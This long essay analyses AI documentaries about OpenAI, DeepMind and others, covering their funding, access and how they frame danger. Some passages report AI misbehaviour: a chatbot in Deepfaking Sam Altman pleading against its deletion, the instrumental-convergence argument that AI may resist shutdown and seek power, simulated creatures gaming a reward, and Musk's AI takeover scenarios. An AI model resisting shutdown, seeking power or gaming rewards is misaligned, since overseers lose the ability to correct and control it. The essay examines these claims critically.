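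An online copy of a film database lists a single executive producer, Jonas Schneider, who may connect the film more closely to OpenAI. Berner and colleagues list a Jonas Schneider among the developers of the system behind the 2017 program. According to The Org's *Jonas Schneider*, this engineer joined OpenAI in 2016 and founded a company called Daedalus in 2019. If they are the same person, someone who had worked on the project may have helped to pay for the film about it. But a copied database is poor evidence, executive producers don't always put in money, and the engineer had left OpenAI by the time the film came out.

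One of the producers, Jennifer 8. Lee, is a former New York Times reporter who has worked on several other documentaries. According to her biography for a screening by CS50, Harvard's introductory computer science course, she co-led a seed fund for Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman ran until 2019. This may have helped the filmmakers get access, though nobody has said so.

The museum's event page promised "unfettered access to the team's breakthroughs and stumbles". Herschberger says that OpenAI provided footage as well as access, so the company, or someone working for it, shot part of what viewers see. Historians would want to know which part, since a company decides when to film itself and which recordings to hand over.

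None of this makes the film misleading. It leaves out Musk's departure from the board and the new for-profit arm, but its subject is a team and a game, and Herschberger was open about those limits. Teal writes in Film Threat that it can make you "cheer against the humans". It has that effect because Herschberger spent most of his time with the people who built the AI, and OpenAI is unlikely to have minded.

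### Sutskever before ChatGPT

*iHuman* is a 99-minute film about AI, surveillance and power, made by Norwegian and Danish companies. Apple TV advertises the film's "deep access" to the AI industry. At OpenAI, this meant conversations with Sutskever, whom the British Council lists as one of three principal cast members. There is no sign that OpenAI paid for the film or had a say in it.

Schei interviewed Sutskever between 2016 and 2019. Sutskever says that AI will solve disease and poverty, and that it will make fake news "a million times worse". He expects automated weapons and thinks AI could make a dictatorship permanent. He says AGI might harm people without hating them, just as people may be fond of animals but don't ask their permission before building a highway.

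These interviews are good evidence that OpenAI's chief scientist held such views years before the company had a chatbot to sell. They weaken the criticism that AI companies talk about danger to make their products sound powerful, but they don't refute it. OpenAI was competing for donations and researchers at the time, and saying the stakes were very high could have helped attract both.

On 2 November 2023, the Guardian released *Ilya*, a short film made from this footage. The newspaper calls Sutskever "the AI scientist shaping the world" in the subtitle, and says in its introduction that he spoke to Schei while "developing the chat language model between 2016 and 2019". That is misleading, because OpenAI's first GPT model dates from June 2018 and ChatGPT from November 2022, and for much of the period the company was better known for games and robotics. Berner and colleagues list Sutskever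 among the developers of the first Dota program. The new introduction makes his remarks about a hypothetical future system sound as if they were about a product viewers already had on their phones.

Fifteen days later, OpenAI's board fired Altman, and Sutskever was one of the directors who voted for it. The short film had about 221,000 views on YouTube when people began sharing it as a guide to his thinking, and the count later reached 650,823. About two-thirds of those views therefore came after the firing, when many viewers would have known Sutskever as the man who had tried to remove Altman. They could naturally take his old interviews about dangerous AI as an explanation of his vote.

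The record supports this only in part. The board said Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit in 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. His fears about AGI may well have made Altman's honesty seem more important, but the interviews were at least four years old when he voted, so they can't show what he was thinking then. They also don't help explain why, three days later, he said he regretted his part in the firing and signed a letter calling for Altman's return.

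### A chatbot in Altman's place

Lough, whose documentary *Telemarketers* had been nominated for an Emmy, told Nolan (2026) of Fortune that he expected Altman to become as big as Steve Jobs. Lough had already promised studios an interview with Altman, who never answered his emails or calls, according to *Sam Altman turned down a documentary’s requests to talk* (Liedtke, 2026).

In May 2024, OpenAI released a voice for ChatGPT that sounded very much like the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had refused to let the company use hers. OpenAI said it had hired a different actress and hadn't meant to imitate Johansson. Lough decided that this gave him licence to copy Altman, and commissioned an engineer in India to build a "Sam Bot". He told Liedtke that he was "as close to bulletproof as possible", although lawyers in the film warn him about the risks. His argument has some force as a point about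 fairness, but it is weaker as law, because whatever OpenAI did to Johansson doesn't give someone else the right to use Altman's voice.

Liedtke thought the bot in *Deepfaking Sam Altman* "nails" Altman's contemplative manner and slow, soothing delivery, and that anyone who also saw the real Altman interviewed in *The AI Doc* would notice the likeness. Lough's film also shows how easily people grow attached to a chatbot, since he brings the bot into his home and then struggles over whether to delete it.

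Viewers can't learn anything new about Altman from the bot. If an answer matches his public statements, they could have got it from him, and if it doesn't, they have no reason to suppose that he believes it. Lough seems to agree, because he told Nolan that he had learned little to nothing about Altman himself. The production also hired an actor to play Altman from a script generated by ChatGPT, which made the result even less representative of him.

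The scene viewers are most likely to remember has the same weakness. When Lough considers switching the bot off for good, it produces the line "I am not just a tool" and an argument that he should keep it alive for the greater good. Liedtke treats this as a sign of the technology's tendency towards manipulation and self-preservation. Language models have shown such behaviour in controlled tests, but this bot was built to play a character in a film about whether to delete it. *Deepfaking Sam Altman AI Film Review*, on RogerEbert.com, says that parts of the film seem scripted and acted. Without the bot's instructions and a full log of its conversations, nobody can tell how much of the plea the filmmakers encouraged. The real Altman told Forbes that an AI could one day take over his job and that he "would never stand in the way of that".

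The refusal is also evidence, but it is weak. OpenAI didn't answer Liedtke's question about why Altman had ignored the requests. Altman sat for *The AI Doc*, so he clearly had no general objection to documentaries. He may have distrusted Lough, or his staff may never have passed on the messages.

### What OpenAI has instead

Kohs's crew filmed at DeepMind for five years, and nobody is known to have done the same at OpenAI. Such a crew could have recorded the argument in 2019 over whether to publish GPT-2, an early language model that the company at first withheld as too easy to misuse. It could also have filmed the release of ChatGPT and the five days when Altman was out as chief executive. But those scenes might never have reached an audience. *The Thinking Game* seems to contain nothing about DeepMind's failed talks with Google, although Kohs was filming there at the time. A film about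 OpenAI made this way might also have been flattering, and the company might have kept the unused footage private.

Musk's lawsuit made public years of emails between OpenAI's founders and sworn testimony about the firing, while little of that kind has emerged about DeepMind's talks with Google. But few people read court exhibits, and most will know OpenAI from news clips and interviews with its executives. Some of those interviews are very friendly. On the Y Combinator podcast, Altman joined Brockman and Sidor to discuss the Dota project, and part of the conversation reassures listeners that they don't need a doctorate in AI to work at OpenAI. When the company backed a film, it chose a cartoon. TweakTown's *OpenAI backs AI animated film Critterz* presents the project as a way to show Hollywood that OpenAI's tools make films cheaper.

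Independent directors have started to cover OpenAI, and Sutskever comes across better than Altman. In Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, Geoffrey Hinton, who once taught Sutskever, calls him "very brave" for his part in Altman's firing, Variety reported.

The drama *Artificial* (2026) gives him the same role. Luca Guadagnino's film is about the five days in November 2023, with Andrew Garfield as Altman and Yura Borisov as Sutskever, according to eChai's *Founder Notes AI*. Bogen (2026), in *We saw ‘Artificial’ before everyone else*, describes a scheming Altman and calls Sutskever the film's beating heart. Amazon MGM Studios backed the $40 million production but dropped it in June 2026. Bogen states as fact that the reason was Amazon's business with OpenAI, which had agreed in November 2025 to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon. That explanation is disputed, and AINauten's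 *Andrew Garfield takes on Sam Altman in creepy first teaser for Artificial* says only that Amazon dropped the film "amid" the partnership. The timing fits, and Amazon had an obvious reason to avoid insulting the chief executive of such a large customer. But Bogen also reports that Netflix, A24 and Focus Features stayed away, and Focus had released *The AI Doc* only months earlier. They may have feared similar trouble, or doubted that an expensive, gloomy film about a boardroom would make its money back. Neon, a smaller distributor, took it on, premiered it at the New York Film Festival on 5 October and will open it in American cinemas on 25 December. If Amazon did act to protect the deal, the film lost a large distributor and some months as a result, but wasn't kept from the public.

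## How the films of 2017 to 2024 present danger

Chris Paine's *Do You Trust This Computer?* is about danger almost from start to finish, while Greg Kohs's two films about DeepMind mention it only occasionally. Paine's film also features DeepMind and presents it as a threat to the world. Kohs's *The Thinking Game* presents it as a laboratory that takes such threats seriously.

### Everything that could go wrong

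The Film Collaborative's *Do You Trust This Computer Dialogue List* (2018) transcribes Paine's film. Before the title appears, viewers hear about surveillance, mass unemployment and autonomous weapons, and the computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord predicts that machines will "eventually be killing us".

The film then turns to the benefits of AI. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who has lost several relatives in car accidents, thinks automation could almost eliminate such accidents. A doctor describes a program that has processed a million mammograms. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, says he came to find it a bit naive to assume that a smarter machine must be a better one, and most of the film after that is a warning.

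| Topic, in film order | Main speakers | Clips, footage and music notes |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data and how machines learn | The reporter John Markoff, Jerry Kaplan, Andrew Ng | "Hard stop" in the music after a warning about Google |
| Jobs | The author James Barrat, Sean Gourley | *Forbidden Planet*; riots in Europe |
| Robots that read or imitate emotions | Rana el Kaliouby, Hiroshi Ishiguro | *Ex Machina* |
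| Autonomous weapons | Russell, Gourley, the military analyst Peter Singer | *The Matrix*, *RoboCop* |
| Superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people | Musk, Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark | Atari games; a nuclear explosion |
| Trust and machine consciousness | The doctor Brian Herman, Hod Lipson, Horvitz | Brain surgery; early aeroplanes |
| The 2010 stock market crash and Microsoft's racist chatbot | Kaplan, the journalist Hannes Grassegger | News reports |
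| Facebook and the votes of 2016 | The screenwriter Jonathan Nolan, the psychologist Michal Kosinski, Grassegger | Old footage of dictatorships; a sales talk by Cambridge Analytica |
| Merging with machines, and the "immortal dictator" | Musk, Nolan | *Ex Machina*; "Big hit" in the music |

Nolan, who co-created the television series *Westworld*, complains that Hollywood has "inoculated" people against the idea of machines taking over by telling the story so often that they no longer listen. But the film surrounds his complaint with clips from the *Terminator* films, *2001* and *WarGames*, which adds to the problem. Nolan also speaks nearly thirty times, more than any of the scientists and about twice as often as Musk.

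Singer gives a better reason to take fiction seriously. Before the First World War, Arthur Conan Doyle wrote a story about submarines blockading Britain, and the Royal Navy laughed at it. Germany's submarine attacks then horrified Americans, yet five hours after Pearl Harbor their own navy received orders to do the same to Japan. This is a strong argument that a country at war quickly drops its scruples, which bears on Gourley's question of what the United States will do if China and Russia deploy weapons that choose their own targets. But because nobody counts the stories that turned out to be wrong, the example is weak evidence that science fiction can predict the future.

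Some of the footage doesn't fit the argument it accompanies. When Nolan says that violence follows job losses, the film cuts to riots that the dialogue list describes as "Greece or Spain rioting over collapsed economy". Those countries were in a debt crisis unrelated to robots.

### Harms that exist and harms that might

The film rarely makes clear which dangers already exist. Nolan draws the distinction once, saying that people worry about a superintelligent chess master when much cruder AI can disrupt a civilisation. His remark introduces the material on Facebook, but this comes after the section on superintelligence, so viewers learn about the news feed with Musk's predictions still in mind.

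Several of the real cases are also less alarming than they look. Gourley says that a $500 AI is beating the best human pilots, but it had beaten a retired colonel in a flight simulator. In the stock market crash of May 2010, a trillion dollars of value disappeared within minutes, as Kaplan says, but most of it came back the same afternoon. American regulators blamed a very large automated sale and the fast trading programs that reacted to it. One speaker calls the crash "AI run amok", though such programs mostly followed fixed rules.

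The film is more careful about Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data to target voters. Nolan says "allegedly" and "if we believe the hype" when linking it to Brexit and Donald Trump's election. That caution was right, because Britain's Information Commissioner concluded in 2020 that the company had not taken part in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries. But the film shows Trump being sworn in straight after the company's sales talk, so viewers may not notice the qualifiers.

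Musk's claims about DeepMind are the worst example. He says that its AI can win at any game, although it had failed completely at one of the Atari games. He also says that it has "administrator-level access" to Google's servers to save energy, and that a small software update could let it take over the company's whole system. At the time, DeepMind's program recommended settings for the cooling equipment in data centres, and Google's staff decided whether to use them. A later version controlled the cooling directly, within limits the operators set. Nobody from DeepMind appears in the film to explain this, and no other speaker questions his claims.

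There is a good argument that present harms are evidence about future ones. Kosinski explains that Facebook's system had the single task of keeping people engaged and carried it out without understanding what fake news was. Russell describes a much more capable machine that pursues a cure for cancer in a way that conflicts with other things people care about. In both cases, the machine pursues its goal without accounting for anything its designers left out. If this already happens with a news feed, there is reason to worry about systems that people can't switch off.

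But the film puts these two passages far apart and never connects them. Kaplan comes closest, saying that programs will "relentlessly pursue" a goal, but he is talking about the stock market. Without the explanation, it is mostly the film's mood that makes each harm seem more serious because of the other. Press coverage made the same jump. Nerdist began with targeted advertising and identity theft, then moved in its next paragraph to "the most alarming aspect", AI that outgrows its creators. Brown noted in *Elon Musk Urges People to Watch Chris Paine's A.I. Movie* that the film came out just as people were learning that Cambridge Analytica might have taken data on 87 million Facebook users. Many viewers would already have had good reason to distrust technology companies.

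### The immortal dictator

The film's last and most famous interview line comes from Musk. He says the least frightening future he can imagine is one in which AI is at least "democratized", because otherwise one company or a small group could develop a "god-like" superintelligence and take over the world. He adds that a human dictator will eventually die, but an AI would live forever, and people would have "an immortal dictator from which we could never escape". GeekWire called this the money quote.

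Musk assumes that one group will get so far ahead that no rival can stop it, and that superior intelligence will be enough to give that group control of armies, factories and governments. Neither is certain, because two laboratories might stay within months of each other, and a very clever system would still depend for a time on people to supply its electricity and replace its chips.

Musk also switches from one disaster to another. At first, people take over the world with the help of an AI, but by the end the AI is in charge. If people stay in control, they still grow old and die, though they might use the AI to keep their successors in power indefinitely. Ilya Sutskever's warning in *iHuman* about permanent dictatorship makes sense in this case. If the AI is in charge, its owners have lost control of it, and Musk doesn't explain how that happened.

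The point about death is weaker than it sounds, because a tyranny can outlast its ruler, as North Korea's government has done twice. Tyrannies also end through coups, revolts and lost wars, so an AI ruler would be inescapable only if it could prevent all of these. It might do so by watching everyone and commanding machines that never refuse an order. The argument would then depend mainly on surveillance and obedient weapons, which the film has already covered without linking them to this scene.

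Musk's remedy conflicts with the film's section on weapons, where Russell warns that a single person could use autonomous weapons against large numbers of people after writing "a little program". If so, spreading powerful AI widely would protect people from a single tyrant but would also arm thousands of murderers. There may be a good balance between these risks, but nobody in the film discusses it or mentions that OpenAI, which Musk was still helping to fund, was founded partly to make AI widely available.

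His other remedy is to "merge with AI or be left behind", the idea behind his company Neuralink. Nolan sets up this idea by calling humans "the last analog object in a digital universe". But GeekWire reports that when the two men shared a stage a few weeks before the premiere, Nolan was sceptical about getting a brain implant and said, "I'm keeping my brain air-gapped." The film would have been better if it had included this disagreement.

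### What Paine wanted and what critics saw

In a *Director's Statement* in August 2018, Paine wrote that he wanted to explore "the shadow side of tech" and hoped to inspire people to keep it working for the greater good. He described the film's biggest concern as "the existential threat posed by autonomous weapons". The weapons section is one of the film's longest and clearest, but it ends just past the middle, and the film closes with superintelligence instead.

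Critics mostly found *Do You Trust This Computer?* watchable but thin. In *‘Do You Trust This Computer?’ lays out a scary case*, a review for the Los Angeles Times, Murray (2018) called it engaging and alarming but "breezy to a fault", because articulate people get time to cover only the basics. MaryAnn, in *Do You Trust This Computer? documentary review*, found it "frustratingly scattershot" but thought its warnings worthy. On Rotten Tomatoes, 69% of 13 critics were favourable. The Village Voice's critic said it went no deeper than the Sunday papers, while The Hollywood Reporter's thought it more thoughtful than some earlier films on the subject.

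*Documentary Review* (2018), from Roger's Movie Nation, made the most serious complaint, that this persuasive film has no "action" step. The film tells people to worry and then suggests that worrying won't help. Horvitz wonders, over surveillance footage, whether to worry about machines beyond human control and adds, "I'm not sure it's going to help." The closing title mentions that the industry has almost no regulations, which hints at a remedy, but the film doesn't propose one.

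Nonfics predicted that most of the film would be obsolete within months, and parts of it are. But David Ferrucci, who led development of IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, says in it that a computer will learn to build understanding by itself within three to five years. That period ended in 2023, shortly after the release of ChatGPT. People still argue over whether systems like ChatGPT understand anything, but his forecast looks more plausible now than it did to many of the film's first viewers.

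### How AI documentaries sound

Notes in Paine's dialogue list show that the filmmakers used sound deliberately. The music stops after the blogger Tim Urban says that even Google may not know what it is becoming, and it "kicks in" after Nolan says that people are creating a new form of life. The list also includes a note for a "visual moment to give Elon a breath".

In *Establishing counterpoints in the sonic framing of AI narratives* (*AI and Ethics*, 2023), the sociologists Chubb and Beer studied such choices in ten documentaries, including *AlphaGo*, *iHuman* and *The Social Dilemma* but not Paine's film. They noted recurring sounds and themes, interviewed five directors, composers and sound artists, and then sorted the material by theme.

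In music, counterpoint means combining two or more independent melodies. Chubb and Beer use it as a metaphor in which humans are one melody and machines another, and describe four ways in which films combine them:

- In "matching voices", the sound fits the picture and keeps human and machine apart. A robot might speak in a glitchy monotone, for example.
- In "the dominant line", one side drowns out the other. The BBC's *Hyper Evolution* uses grand, rising strings for robots taking over a factory floor.
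- In "being offset", contrasting sounds present competing views. The same programme gives the Japanese android Erica gentle strings, then switches to a pounding synthesiser for Western fears.
- In "pronounced mixing", listeners can't tell where the machine ends. One sound designer used insect noises for the neurons of a brain.

Erica appears in Paine's film too. Just before viewers meet her, Barrat says that people will treat machines like children and "pay the price". Then Ishiguro, her creator, walks down a dark hallway and turns on the lights. He wants robots to keep elderly people company, but the staging has already made her seem frightening.

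The study is more useful for its vocabulary than as evidence about audiences, because Chubb and Beer didn't test any viewers. They acknowledge that earlier research disagrees about how much background music changes opinions, though one interviewee said that a score "is manipulative." The detailed examples come from other films in the sample, so the article contains little about *AlphaGo*.

Chubb and Beer also suggest that independent filmmakers tend to treat AI with more nuance than those with large budgets, and they class *AlphaGo* as "indie/arthouse". That label is doubtful because a team at Google arranged the first shoot. They left filmmakers' incentives for later research, and their sample can't settle the question without better information about who paid for each film.

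### Danger in the DeepMind films

The cast list of *AlphaGo* includes Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, the book that did most to spread the idea of machines escaping human control, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who co-founded a centre at Cambridge that studies existential risk. Reviewers seem to have paid little attention to either. The Verge's reviewer thought the film's central question was what people can learn from losing.

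The most instructive scene about danger in *AlphaGo* takes place in London, where DeepMind's researchers run out of time to fix the program's delusions before the match. Going ahead was reasonable because only pride was at stake. But developers of far more important systems face the same choice between fixing a known fault and meeting a deadline, and the film treats it purely as suspense.

*The Thinking Game* covers danger in much more detail. Machine-generated summaries of the film rarely name the speakers, but they place the main warnings at the same points in the film.

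| Place in the film | Warnings | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Rapid progress, and a global summit on AI safety | Hassabis's fascination with the mind |
| After the StarCraft matches | Military use, surveillance, loss of control, the Manhattan Project | Hassabis's first computer and his career in games |
| After AlphaFold's first contest | Badly chosen goals, lost jobs, disinformation, the race to AGI | AlphaFold's success |
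| Ending | AI gathering speed like a boulder rolling downhill | A call for responsible stewardship |

None of the digests includes timings. Three of the 30 statements in Wordspike's digest are mainly about danger. If the digest followed the film's proportions, danger would take up, as a rough guess, about eight of the film's 84 minutes.

The second group of warnings is the darkest. One speaker is "very worried" about military uses of AI, and another says, "You can't look at gunpowder and only make a firecracker." Video Highlight's summary also mentions AI that outsmarts financial markets and researchers and subdues people with weapons they can't understand. This closely resembles a passage in a 2014 newspaper article by Stephen Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek. Paine dedicated his film to Hawking and interviewed two of the other three, so the two films draw on some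 of the same ideas.

*The Thinking Game* then compares DeepMind's work to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists, led by Robert Oppenheimer, supposedly got carried away by the excitement and thought about the morality too late. Hassabis draws the lesson that moving fast and breaking things is "exactly what we should not be doing". The lesson is sensible but incomplete. In July 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard and dozens of colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb without first giving Japan a chance to surrender. They had thought about the morality in time, but they didn't control the weapon. For a laboratory that Google owns, this is the more uncomfortable part of the comparison, and it doesn't appear in the digests.

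(Szilard is in Paine's film as well. Russell tells how he read in 1933 that a leading physicist had dismissed atomic energy, and soon worked out how a chain reaction could release it. Paine's film uses him to show that a breakthrough can come sooner than experts expect.)

The passage on goals is about what would happen if people told an AGI to make humanity happy but defined happiness badly. A machine that maximises some measure of happiness could raise the measure without improving anyone's life. An earlier scene contains a harmless example of this problem. Simulated creatures learn to move in return for rewards, and according to Wordspike some walk backwards because it is efficient. The reward did not depend on which way they faced. Connecting the two scenes would have explained the danger better than a warning, but none of the digests mentions the film doing so.

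Someone at DeepMind then says that AGI "is coming whether we do it here at Deep Mind or not", so people should create institutions to protect themselves. Deciphr AI's notes also quote a speaker who worries that humanity is getting worse at global coordination. Both may be right, but if AGI is inevitable, there is no reason to ask whether DeepMind should slow down, and the responsibility passes to governments.

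### Google's promise

Only one of these passages contains a commitment that viewers could check. According to Video Highlight, the film says that Google promised, when it bought DeepMind, not to use the laboratory's technology for "military surveillance". Wordspike mentions surveillance and a vow against weapons. TIME reported in 2024 that the promise covered military and surveillance purposes.

Google made a separate public commitment in June 2018, after employees protested its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Its new AI principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. The next month, Hassabis and DeepMind signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. In his statement, Paine celebrates this as a result of public outcry.

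On 4 February 2025, Google removed that list from its principles. Hassabis explained the change in a blog post written with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". The revised principles still referred to human rights and international law, but they no longer ruled out weapons or surveillance.

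*The Thinking Game* had premiered eight months before the change, so the first version couldn't have mentioned it. But the film went on sale the same month as the change, opened in Britain on 21 March, and reached its largest audience after Google released it free that November. Wordspike's digest of 1 December 2025 still includes the promise and doesn't mention the change. The filmmakers had updated the ending to add the Nobel Prize, so they could have added a line about the change too.

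In the film's defence, the 2014 promise and the 2018 principles are separate documents. Google has never published the terms of the promise, and dropping the principles didn't automatically cancel it. But a promise about DeepMind's technology meant something quite different after 2023, when DeepMind took over the development of Google's main AI models. In December 2025, two weeks after the film's free release, the Pentagon announced that it was giving its staff access to Gemini, which DeepMind builds. Using Gemini for office work is very different from using it in weapons, but it is still hard to reconcile with a promise of no military use.

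*Why I left Google DeepMind*, by a former employee, describes a later dispute over what its author calls Google's "own unethical deal with the military". The author asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 pledge on killer robots, to use his influence to stop the deal, and doubts that Dean did so. This is one side of the argument, but it suggests that the commitments of 2018 depended heavily on individuals' willingness to challenge their employer.

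The missing update counts clearly against the YouTube version by the standard for omissions, because the change was unfavourable and public, and it undermined a reassurance that the film includes. It doesn't count against the version shown at Tribeca.

### Information or reassurance?

Karthik Chidambaram wrote in his notes on *The Thinking Game* that the film "doesn't look away from the risks", which is a fair reaction. It covers military use, surveillance, unemployment, disinformation and loss of control, and some of this must have been awkward for DeepMind. One speaker admits that "It really feels like we're in a race to AGI", which a cautious developer would not want to say. A viewer new to the subject would learn a good deal.

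The less generous reading is that the warnings make DeepMind look responsible. They are mostly about what humanity, governments or unnamed bad actors might do, and seldom about a DeepMind decision that someone opposed. They are also followed by reassuring scenes. After the Manhattan Project, viewers meet a clever boy with a computer, and after the race to AGI they watch AlphaFold succeed. This order doesn't prove an intention to reassure, because a sympathetic editor might choose it simply to vary the tone.

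The film informs viewers about AI's dangers in general. On how DeepMind handles them, it offers only good intentions and Google's promise, which was badly out of date by the time most people could watch. Paine's film has the opposite fault, since it lets Musk accuse DeepMind of building a Trojan horse and gives the laboratory no chance to reply. Nobody in either film asks DeepMind hard questions about its safety work.

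## The AI Doc and the people who appeared in it

Daniel Roher interviewed the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind for *The AI Doc*, which gave him a chance to ask the questions missing from the earlier films. He asked nearly everyone about having children.

### A father looks for reassurance

Roher and his wife, the filmmaker Caroline Lindy, were expecting their first child, and he wanted to know whether people who understand AI would start a family now. Inskeep (2026) played some of the answers on the radio in *Expert talks about the Pentagon's use of artificial intelligence*. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wants to get through "this critical period" first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and expects advanced AI to kill everyone, would have children "in some other world than this world".

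Both directors were about to become fathers, and the team built the film around that, which gave the producers a single story to tell about AI. Daniel Kwan explained on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast that a film about nuclear war can show one obvious catastrophe, but AI could go wrong in so many ways that "you could make a million movies". Roher, who had at first flatly refused the job, later told the Sundance audience that it was "really a film about my family", Silverstein reported.

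Asking about children gets experts to talk like ordinary people, but it is a poor way to find out who is right, because the answers depend on temperament as much as evidence. Roher told Toronto Life that his grandfather was 14 when the Nazis deported him to Auschwitz, and was the only one in his family to survive. His grandfather then moved to Canada and raised children there. People start families even in terrible times, so the decision to have children is not a reliable sign of what they expect to happen.

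The team interviewed more than 40 people on camera and ended up with over 3,300 pages of transcripts. They had hoped to finish in nine months and took two and a half years. Reviewers divide the film up in slightly different ways, but the order is roughly this:

| Part | Main speakers | What viewers hear |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Yudkowsky, Hendrycks, Connor Leahy, Jeffrey Ladish, Ajeya Cotra, Tristan Harris | People may be unable to control machines smarter than they are |
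| Hope | Peter Diamandis, Guillaume Verdon, Reid Hoffman, Daniela Amodei | AI will transform medicine and end scarcity |
| Present harms and the race | Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Karen Hao, Daniel Kokotajlo | Deepfakes, water use, underpaid workers, lost jobs |
| The people in charge | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis | The risks are real, and stopping would be very hard |
| Ending | Harris and others | The future is undecided, so viewers should act |

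Roher moves from the first part to the second because Lindy, after hearing about human extinction, tells him to go and find some hope.

In the section on danger, Ladish, of the research group Palisade Research, explains the argument that specialists call instrumental convergence. Whatever goal a machine has, it will usually do better if it stays switched on and gains more power, so it may resist people who want to turn it off even though nobody gave it that aim. Another speaker compares people to ants on the site of a new highway, much as Ilya Sutskever did with animals in *iHuman*. *The AI Doc* gives viewers a clearer reason to worry than Chris Paine's film, which mostly showed alarming footage.

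The optimists' case is weaker. Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE competitions, points out that technology has improved people's lives throughout history. Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos, adds that people are always afraid of new technology. These points are some evidence that today's fears are exaggerated, but they don't rebut Ladish's argument, because earlier inventions didn't have goals of their own.

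Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who worries about existential risk, calls the film "a brilliant piece of work" in his *Movie Review*. He says the optimists' lack of arguments lets outsiders see that the "nothing to worry about" side doesn't have any good ones. But viewers can't infer that from the film, because the editors used a tiny part of 3,300 pages and may have cut the optimists' better arguments or never asked for them. Mowshowitz himself cites the economist Robin Hanson, who says better arguments exist.

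### What the three executives said

Altman's best-known line in the film, which gets a nervous laugh, is his answer when asked whether he is scared: "No, I'm not scared. I'm expecting in March." TechRepublic's *New Sundance Film Examines AI Anxiety, Power, and the Future of Humanity* (2026) reports that he also says children born now will never be smarter than AI, and that this unsettles him a bit. He answers "That is impossible" when Roher asks him to promise that everything will be all right.

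He does have a plan for making AI safe. OpenAI will release its systems step by step, test them and learn from what goes wrong, and he says it can be careful because it is ahead of its competitors. Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic even then. A more basic problem is that a company whose safety depends on being ahead has a reason to go faster whenever a rival catches up. The film has just warned about this race, but reviewers don't mention Roher pointing out the connection.

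Dario Amodei tells would-be parents to do whatever they would have done anyway. He wants governments to help laboratories coordinate on safety, but says, "This train isn't going to stop." Hassabis argues that coordination would have to be international and that stopping would work only if everyone agreed, including China. He also describes some benefits he hopes for.

These answers are more candid than some critics acknowledge. TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026) describes the chief executives as assuring everyone that they should have a child because everything will be great. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and several investors who appear in the film come close to that view. Her brother, Dario Amodei, and Sam Altman are more guarded.

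### Emily Bender's two interviews

Bender, a computational linguist and prominent critic of AI companies, appears in both *The AI Doc* and *Ghost in the Machine*, which premiered at Sundance a day apart. In Muldowney and Bender (2026), *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, she says she agreed to talk to Roher because she thought he wanted to make sense of what people say about AI so he could inform his audience. In her view, he instead made "a vehicle for hype of the doomer-booster variety" and let himself be "buffeted" by whoever he had just met.

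Roher presents the third part of the film as a new round of conversations, in which he tries to find a way between the pessimists and the optimists. Bender's most useful observation is that many of the clips come from interviews viewers have already seen, so Roher had heard at least some of these people's caveats before he supposedly went looking for them.

Some dates also suggest that the film's order is partly an effect of editing. When he was interviewed, Altman was expecting a child in March. He became a father in 2025, so the interview took place more than a year before the film opened. Around the time of the film's release, Roher told Toronto Life that he had a two-year-old son. Unless he was rounding up, he was already a father when he spoke to Altman, although the film's story is about a man waiting for his child to be born.

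Documentary makers routinely rearrange footage to make a film coherent, but the order matters more than usual here because viewers follow Roher as he changes his mind. They may trust his conclusion because he seems to have heard out each side in turn. Ted Tremper, the producer who found the interviewees, says that Roher was indeed "convinced by different people that he speaks to at different times". Mowshowitz also thinks the story is essentially true. Both may well be right about Roher's feelings, but viewers can't tell from the film when he had them.

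Bender mainly complains that the pessimists and the optimists both feed the hype by describing AI as immensely powerful. Someone who doubts that AI is so powerful will find the first half of the film one-sided, however evenly Roher divides the time. Mowshowitz reports that Verdon found the film pretty balanced and that Rob Bensinger of MIRI highly recommended it. Praise from both camps shows that Roher treated them fairly, but it doesn't answer Bender's complaint, because it doesn't show that he chose the right two groups.

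The producers knew about this objection. Tremper ended every interview by asking how the team could ruin a documentary about AI. Some people said by making a killer-robot movie, and others said by ignoring that the whole thing is hype meant to raise money and share prices. The team included the second group in the film, but only after a long stretch of predictions of extinction and paradise.

Bender is hardly neutral, since her own views get far more room in *Ghost in the Machine*, the film she prefers. But she is right about some details. One speaker in *The AI Doc* claims that AI can make pictures "from scratch", but image generators depend on enormous collections of other people's pictures. Bender is less convincing when she calls the technology that both camps expect "imaginary". It doesn't exist yet, but laboratories keep building systems that can do things their predecessors couldn't,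 and Roher was trying to ask whether that will continue.

### Accountability or free publicity

Tremper makes the best case for putting the executives on screen. He says that the makers of leaded petrol and asbestos hid what they knew about the dangers, whereas the heads of AI companies openly admit that their products could be catastrophic. Roher asks them for reassurance and doesn't get it. A viewer who hears Altman say that he can't promise a good outcome learns something important from the person best placed to know, and can quote it back to him.

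TheWrap's critic thinks The AI Doc never really deals with the "gigantic conflict of interest" of interviewees such as Altman and Amodei, who need people to adopt AI as fast as possible. The critic says the film lets each side speak at length unchallenged, then ends with the "generic" lesson that both sides have problems and everyone must do their best.

In *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece for doomers and accelerationists*, a review for The Verge, Pulliam-Moore (2026) attributes the film's faults to "too much access and not enough thought". Pulliam-Moore calls Roher's questions to Altman and Amodei softballs and likens the first half of the film to an overlong advertisement. The critic prefers the third part, in which journalists and former insiders explain that AI systems reflect the companies that make them, but finds it too hurried, with little time for subjects such as the people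 who process training data for very low pay.

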